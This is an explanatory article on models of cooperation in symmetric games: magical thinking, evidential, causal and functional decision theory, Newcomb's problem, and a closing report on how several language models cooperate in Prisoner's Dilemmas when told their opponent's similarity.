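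Another possibility is that some people cooperate because they are optimistic about how others will behave. Daley and Sadowski reply that this explanation is inconsistent with equilibrium, because cooperators and defectors would hold different beliefs about the same population and can't both be right. This inconsistency is a problem for the standard models of reciprocity, but real people may disagree about how others behave.

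### Why caring about others leads to different choices

The supplement by Daley and Sadowski shows that standard models of altruism, inequity aversion and reciprocity violate the axioms whenever they produce cooperation. Suppose an altruist values his opponent's payoff at a fraction a of his own, where a differs between players but is always below 1. If he cooperates instead of defecting, a cooperating opponent gains 1 + y and a defecting opponent gains 1 + x. He himself gives up x or y. If P is the probability that the opponent defects, his net gain from cooperating is

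a[(1 − P)(1 + y) + P(1 + x)] − [(1 − P)x + Py].

The net gain from cooperating rises with a player's altruism, a, so the most altruistic players cooperate. Suppose the highest a in the population is 1/2. When the player with this a is indifferent, everyone else is less altruistic and defects, so the probability of facing a defector, P, is 1 and his net gain is (1 + x)/2 − y. In the game (1, 1), this is zero. If x rises to 1.2, his net gain becomes 0.1 and he strictly prefers to cooperate, because he still loses 1 by cooperating but his defecting opponent now receives 2.2 instead of 2. Monotonicity requires him to defect, because x has gone up and y has not gone down.

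If a is spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, the most altruistic 27% or so of players violate either Monotonicity or Continuity.

Inequity aversion and reciprocity fail for a different reason. In the versions Daley and Sadowski examine, from Fehr and Schmidt and from Rabin, a player cooperates only if he expects more than half of his opponents to cooperate. It is therefore always an equilibrium for everyone to defect, and any equilibrium with cooperation has a majority of cooperators. If x rises gradually, cooperation eventually collapses all at once. A strongly reciprocal player then switches from strictly preferring cooperation to strictly preferring defection without ever being indifferent, which violates Continuity. These models also have trouble explaining cooperation rates of 23% or 37%, unless players are mistaken about one another.

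### Errors, warm glow and translucent players

In McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, players choose somewhat randomly but choose better-paying actions more often. Defection always pays more in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so under this model cooperation can never exceed 50%. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, note that cooperation reached almost 80% in an experiment where cooperating gave the other player ten times what it cost. On the standard scale that game is (1/9, 1/9), and a magical thinker cooperates in it if α is above 0.1.

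A warm glow from cooperating can produce the choices the model predicts in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but it doesn't explain why the glow should fade when the opponent has already cooperated, or when the player moves second without seeing the first move. Assumptions about when people feel the glow could be added, but they would make the explanation much less simple.

Capraro and Halpern's own model comes closer to magical thinking. In it, a player intends to cooperate but worries that his opponent will notice if he changes his mind and will defect in response. The players are "translucent", meaning that others can partly see through them. Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring beliefs from face-to-face life into the laboratory, which would explain why they have this worry even when playing strangers at computers. They cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others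 could detect their lies.

Suppose a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. Let q be the probability that the opponent would notice a switch to defection, and s the probability that she otherwise cooperates. The player expects sb − c from cooperating and (1 − q)sb from defecting, so he cooperates if qsb > c. Daley and Sadowski's player cooperates if αb > c, so his expectations about the population do not affect his choice in these games, where x = y.

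The extra factor s appears because a translucent player who defects can cause an opponent who would have cooperated to defect, but cooperating can't cause an opponent who would have defected to cooperate. A magical thinker expects his choice to have both effects. If b is ten times c and the player expects half of his opponents to cooperate, he needs q above 0.2 to cooperate in the translucency model and α above 0.1 in the magical thinking model. An experimenter could try to tell the models apart by changing what people believe about the population in games with x = y. Shafir and Tversky's result doesn't distinguish them, because players in both models defect once they know the opponent's move.

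Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013) propose another alternative, "evidential equilibrium," in which people treat their own actions as evidence of what like-minded players will do. They regard this as a heuristic or bias and apply the concept to the Prisoner's Dilemma and other common games. In John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, players also consider what would happen if everyone changed their action in the same way, but they do so for ethical reasons. Its players all evaluate strategies alike, so it doesn't capture the differences between people that α measures.

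### Hawk–dove and the stag hunt

Magical thinking should also affect behavior in other symmetric games. This makes the theory easier to test, because an experimenter who has estimated α and F from Prisoner's Dilemmas can't adjust them to fit another game.

In hawk–dove, a player does best to be aggressive against a peaceful opponent and peaceful against an aggressive one. With x = 1 and y = −1/2, two doves get 1 each and two hawks get 0, while a hawk who meets a dove gets 2 and leaves the dove 1/2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, the expected gain from playing hawk instead of dove must be zero. If P is the probability that the opponent plays hawk, then (1 − P) − P/2 = 0, so P is 2/3, or about 67%.

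A magical thinker has an additional reason to play dove, since he prefers two doves to two hawks. With F(α) = √α, the cutoff equation becomes

α*/(1 − α*) = 1 − 1.5√α*.

The solution is α* ≈ 0.22, so about 47% of players choose hawk. If the advantage of two doves over two hawks shrinks by a third and the gains from deviating stay the same, the share of hawks rises to about 51%, and it approaches the Nash prediction as that advantage disappears. Experiments by Rubinstein and Salant (2014) find more doves than Nash equilibrium predicts, but this supports only the direction of the effect, not these particular numbers.

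In a stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt the stag together, but hunting it alone is worse than taking the safe option. Here x is negative and y is positive. Standard theory allows everyone to choose the stag or everyone to choose safety. In the magical-thinking model, players with α close to 1 always choose the stag. This makes the stag less risky for players with slightly lower α, who may then choose it too. If y is small enough compared with the loss from abandoning a stag hunter, this process continues until everyone chooses the stag.

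With the square-root distribution and x = −1, everyone hunting the stag is the only equilibrium if y is below about 1.6. This includes y = 1.5, where risk dominance, an established criterion, would select the safe option because y is larger than the loss of 1. At y = 2, the model allows outcomes in which 0%, 39% or 74% of players choose safety. Daley and Sadowski cite experiments showing that people coordinate on the better outcome when it isn't too risky. The model's more distinctive prediction is that groups who cooperate more in Prisoner's Dilemmas also settle on the stag in a wider range of games.

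Daley and Sadowski also extend the model to more than two actions. In a simple two-player public-goods game, it predicts that players contribute either everything or nothing. In an experiment by Capraro and colleagues (2014), about 75% did so, and the share contributing everything rose with the social benefit. Another 20% contributed half regardless of the benefit, which the model doesn't explain.

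### Battle of the sexes

In battle of the sexes, two people want to go out together but prefer different events. Suppose each gets 3 if they meet at his or her own favorite, 1 if they meet at the other's favorite, and 0 if they end up apart. The game is symmetric if the actions are "go to my favorite" and "go to the other person's favorite." If both take the same action, they end up apart.

A magical thinker therefore sees no advantage in being matched on one action rather than the other, so α does not affect his decision. The model predicts the same proportions as the symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which 75% of players choose their own favorite. Experiments on games of this kind generally find proportions close to the Nash prediction, whereas altruism, inequity aversion and reciprocity all predict something different. A warm-glow explanation could imitate the model only if the glow were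 absent in this game but attached to one action or the other in slightly different games, depending on whether ending up apart was slightly better when both players chose their own favorite or when both chose the other's.

The order of moves matters in this game too. Capra and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which pairs tended to meet at the first mover's favorite event, even though the second mover couldn't see the first choice. An imagined best response explains this, because a second mover who could see the choice would follow it. A first mover who expected to be copied would instead expect to end up alone, so a belief in copying doesn't explain the result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, only a belief in copying can lead a selfish player to cooperate.

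## Is it an error? Evidential, causal and functional decision theory

Daley and Sadowski treat magical thinking as an error, but they grant that a person could make exactly the same choices in their games without mistakenly believing that he influences his opponent's choice. He would only have to think that his opponent probably reasons as he does, and take his own choice as evidence of hers.

Such a cooperator could go wrong in two ways. The correlation he believes in might not exist, or it might exist without being a reason to cooperate. Philosophers have mostly argued about cases where such a correlation clearly exists.

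### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known case in 1969. An agent sees an open box with $1,000 in it and a closed box that holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time.

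If the agent takes only the closed box, it is 99% likely to be full, so she can expect $990,000. If she takes both, it is 99% likely to be empty, so she can expect $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. A causal decision theorist replies that the million is already in the closed box or it isn't, and that taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two rules in a way that isolates the difference. Let K stand for the facts that an act A cannot affect, such as what is in the closed box. If A and K together settle the outcome, the rules simplify to

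EDT: value of A = Σ Pr(K | A) · u(K, A)

CDT: value of A = Σ Pr(K) · u(K, A)

where u is the value of the outcome and the sum runs over the possible K. The evidential rule comes from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). James Joyce, who defended the causal rule in 1999, held that the two sides agree on how to value outcomes and disagree only about the point of view from which to assign the probabilities.

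In 1979 David Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Suppose each player gets $1 million if the other cooperates, plus $1,000 if he himself defects. The other player's cooperation corresponds to the million being in the closed box, and defecting corresponds to taking the extra $1,000. The other player replaces the predictor and only has to be similar enough for one player's choice to be evidence of the other's. On the standard scale this is the game (1/999, 1/999), and a magical thinker cooperates in it if α is above 0.001.

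Daley and Sadowski cite Lewis and Jeffrey for the view that similarity makes cooperation the best choice, but neither straightforwardly supports it. Lewis defended causal decision theory and accused evidential reasoners of "managing the news." Jeffrey's 1983 account included a further test, ratification, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that a version of evidential decision theory with this test takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

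The main argument for taking one box is that one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars. Joyce answered that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that we shouldn't think less of an agent for being in a situation that punishes rationality. Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem is too controversial to count against EDT, so they offer another case. John's captors toss a coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds a light flashes, red with 90% probability after tails and green with 90% probability after heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red.

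If John doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, he may be looking at a light he has already rigged, so the red is weaker evidence and the chance is below 90%. An evidential reasoner pays because paying is better news, though it can't change how the coin landed. The argument relies on a disputed view about what John can learn when he doesn't know which round he is in. Still, the case is a much clearer example of what worried Lewis.

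### From correlated beliefs to α

The link between EDT and magical thinking is easy to write down. Let q be the chance that the opponent cooperates given that I cooperate, and q′ the chance given that I defect. An evidential reasoner in the game (x, y) compares

V(c) = q − (1 − q)y and V(d) = q′(1 + x).

Under the belief rule these two chances differ by α, and a cooperator meets a defector with probability (1 − α)P. Therefore

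α = q − q′ and P = (1 − q)/(1 − α).

Someone who thinks he has an 80% chance of meeting a cooperator if he cooperates and a 40% chance if he defects has α = 0.4 and P = 1/3. In the game (1/4, 1/4) he expects 0.75 from cooperating and 0.5 from defecting, so he cooperates. A causal decision theorist uses the same probability of meeting a cooperator for both acts, so defecting always has the higher expected payoff.

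Any belief with q at least as large as q′ has this form. (If q is 1 and q′ is 0, α is 1 and P doesn't matter.) So for a single game, the model allows every positively correlated belief. It restricts beliefs only by requiring α to stay the same across games and P to come from an equilibrium with a shared distribution F.

An evidential reasoner might not meet these requirements. She could reasonably think that a similar person is almost sure to choose as she does when the choice is easy, but may well choose differently when it is close. Her α would then vary from game to game, and her indifference line could bend, violating Convexity. Daley and Sadowski's claim that the two kinds of reasoner behave identically therefore needs a qualification they don't state, that it holds for evidential reasoners who see the same degree of similarity in every game and share the model's equilibrium beliefs.

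Peter Hammond used the two conditional beliefs directly in an earlier economic model, the many-player dilemma in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008). A "quasi-magical" player expects one share of the others to cooperate if he does and a smaller share if he doesn't, and he cooperates if the gap is large enough. Hammond mostly leaves these shares unconstrained, but notes that if only some of the population thinks this way, everyone else defects, so the expected share of cooperators can't exceed the share of quasi-magical thinkers.

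Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium (2007) is a joint belief about all players' actions under which each player's action is best given what it indicates about the others. It leaves open how the actions are correlated, and mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can satisfy it. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, extends the concept to players with private information and lists Daley and Sadowski's among several with similar properties. Daley and Sadowski add a fixed number for each player, which makes it possible to measure the belief from choices.

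### Is the correlation real?

In Daley and Sadowski's model, every player's α is an independent draw and opponents are anonymous. Each player's choice depends on their own draw, so neither choice is evidence of the other, and the true values of q and q′ are equal. Although the paper doesn't put it this way, an evidential reasoner with accurate beliefs about this population would therefore defect in every Prisoner's Dilemma, as a causal reasoner would. So magical thinking is an error in this model, whichever decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem.

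The argument from getting rich doesn't help the magical thinker either. He meets the same mix of opponents as a defector but earns less, by exactly $1 a game in the dollar version.

One might object that real people don't know how cooperative the population is. Suppose a player thinks it equally likely that 60% or 20% of people cooperate, and considers himself typical of the population. If he cooperates, his choice is some evidence for the higher figure, and he should put the chance that his opponent cooperates at 50%, compared with 33% if he defects. His α is then about 0.17, even if he doesn't believe that his choice influences his opponent's. That is enough for him to cooperate in a mild game such as (0.1, 0.1).

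But this argument works only if he learns something new about himself by acting. If he already knows that he is inclined to cooperate, he has the evidence before he acts, and cooperating adds none. Ellery Eells defended EDT along these lines in the 1980s, in an argument known as the tickle defense. The players in the model know their own α, so the evidential argument doesn't justify their cooperation.

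The case is different when the players are copies of each other. Hammond mentions a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard in which two computer programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code, so each can check whether the other is identical to itself. More generally, if a player really faced a copy of himself with probability α, his opponent would match his choice that often, and his α would be correct.

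Even then, not all of the model's beliefs would be true. Suppose every degree of magical thinking is equally common and each player meets a copy with a probability equal to his α. In the game (1/4, 1/4) the cutoff is 0.20, so the 20% of players below it defect. But a player with α = 0.9 plays nine-tenths of his games against copies, so he is seldom anyone's independent opponent. Players with a low α fill that role much more often, and about 36% of independent opponents defect. The players would therefore be right about α but wrong about P. Some other way of matching players might do better, but if players sometimes meet copies, the αs of the two players in a game are not independent draws from a common F.

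### Shared procedures

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out after Daley and Sadowski's paper appeared, is a third view of what a choice can change. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, and counts the results everywhere that procedure runs. If V is the value of the outcome, the three theories tell an agent to maximize

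EDT: E(V | act = a)

CDT: E(V | do(act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(output of my decision procedure = a))

The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting one variable to a chosen value and recalculating only the variables that depend on it. In CDT the variable is a physical act, and in FDT it is the result of a computation.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's main example, an agent plays the million-dollar dilemma against a psychological twin in a separate room who reasons exactly as she does. A CDT agent defects, as does her twin, and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, so she cooperates and both get $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but their answers match because they are computing the same sum. By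 contrast, if both calculators happened to be pink, painting one green would not change the other's color.

An EDT agent also cooperates with her twin. EDT and FDT differ when a correlation has a source other than something that runs or predicts the agent's decision procedure. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking is harmless. On the standard reading, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she will get cancer. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion neither runs her decision procedure nor predicts its output.

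By the same logic, an FDT agent would defect against everyone in Daley and Sadowski's population, because those players compare their own α with a cutoff, and that comparison doesn't depend on the output of her procedure. Suppose instead that a share β of opponents run her procedure and the rest choose independently. Her choice is then matched with probability β, and her decision rule becomes Daley and Sadowski's belief rule with α equal to β. This case isn't in either paper, but it shows that the formula itself contains no mistake.

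The meaning of α would change. In the model, α is a personal trait that a player carries into every game and that differs between people facing the same opponents, but for an FDT agent it is a fact about the opponents. All the agents who share the procedure would have the same β, and the distributions in Daley and Sadowski's model don't allow a block of players to have the same degree.

It is also unclear what β should be for two human strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what depends on a procedure's output, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Twins and identical programs avoid the problem because they are similar by assumption. Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality," in which players reason that others facing the same problem will reach the same answer, is also most convincing in those cases.

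### When the opponent has already moved

In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma nobody can tell these ways of thinking apart, but changing the order of moves, or what players know, can separate them. The table shows what each implies for someone who would cooperate if both players moved at the same time. The FDT row is an inference from Yudkowsky and Soares's other examples.

| | Opponent has yet to move | Opponent has moved, choice unseen | Opponent has visibly cooperated |
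|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in causal influence | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| EDT | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| FDT | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate only if the opponent's move depended on predicting this response |

An EDT agent defects once she has seen the other player's move, because her own choice is no longer evidence about it. The last cell for FDT comes from a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first even when she can see the million. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, so they usually find the second one empty. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000, since the million is there only because her decision procedure outputs that choice.

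Strangers in a laboratory are not reliable predictors, so all three rows fit Shafir and Tversky's finding that cooperation drops when people see the other player's move. The extra cooperation that Morris and colleagues found among first movers is more useful for telling the rows apart. Daley and Sadowski point out that evidential reasoning gives no reason for it, because an opponent's similarity doesn't depend on who goes first. FDT gives no reason for it either. At least some cooperators therefore seem to be making the mistake that Daley and Sadowski describe rather than reasoning as the philosophers do, although the evidence on the order of moves is mixed.

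### Degrees of similarity

Most real opponents fall somewhere between copies and complete strangers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equilibrium for these cases. Everyone starts with the same strategy, and a player considering a switch assumes that a similar opponent would make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the original strategy. The original strategy is a "b-similarity equilibrium" if, under this assumption, no switch would raise the player's expected payoff. At b = 0 this is Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 it gives the same result as Roemer's Kantian equilibrium.

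In the game (x, y), a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects (1 − b)(1 + x) instead of 1, so cooperation is stable against this switch if b ≥ x/(1 + x). A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation expects b − (1 − b)y instead of 0, so defection is stable if b ≤ y/(1 + y). Daley and Sadowski's belief rule gives the same thresholds if everyone has α = b. Kundu and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied such a simple measure of similarity. Their survey of related work covers dependency equilibrium and translucent players but doesn't cite Daley and Sadowski's 2017 paper.

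The two concepts differ once players can randomize. Daley and Sadowski's player expects his opponent to match the action he takes, whereas Kundu and colleagues' player expects his opponent to adopt the same probabilities but draw her action independently. When x is larger than y, a player may then gain by shifting slightly toward randomizing, so their conditions tighten to b ≥ x/(1 + y) for cooperation and b ≤ y/(1 + x) for defection. In the game (4, 1), this makes mutual cooperation unstable even between perfect copies, who do better if each cooperates two-thirds of the time. Under Daley and Sadowski's rule, it is stable once everyone's α reaches 0.8. Kundu and colleagues also treat b as information about a pair of players, not as a private trait, so they have no counterpart to F.

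They tested the idea on nine language models, chosen partly to limit costs. Each model played the game (1, 1), where the threshold is 50%, after reading how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%, while GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout. In the games (1/4, 1/4) and (1/9, 1/9), where the thresholds are 20% and 10%, three of the five models tested cooperated almost fully once similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%.

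The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score was informative. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated when the score was high, even if it came from coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score is not evidence about the opponent, so an EDT agent has no more reason to act on it than a CDT agent does.

Similarity can also give players an ordinary causal reason to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues describe a 2023 game by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues in which each player submits a policy, for instance as computer code. The two policies determine a signal of how different they are, and each policy's action then depends on that signal. Submitting a more exploitative policy can therefore change the signal and so the opponent's action, which even a causal decision theorist has to take into account.
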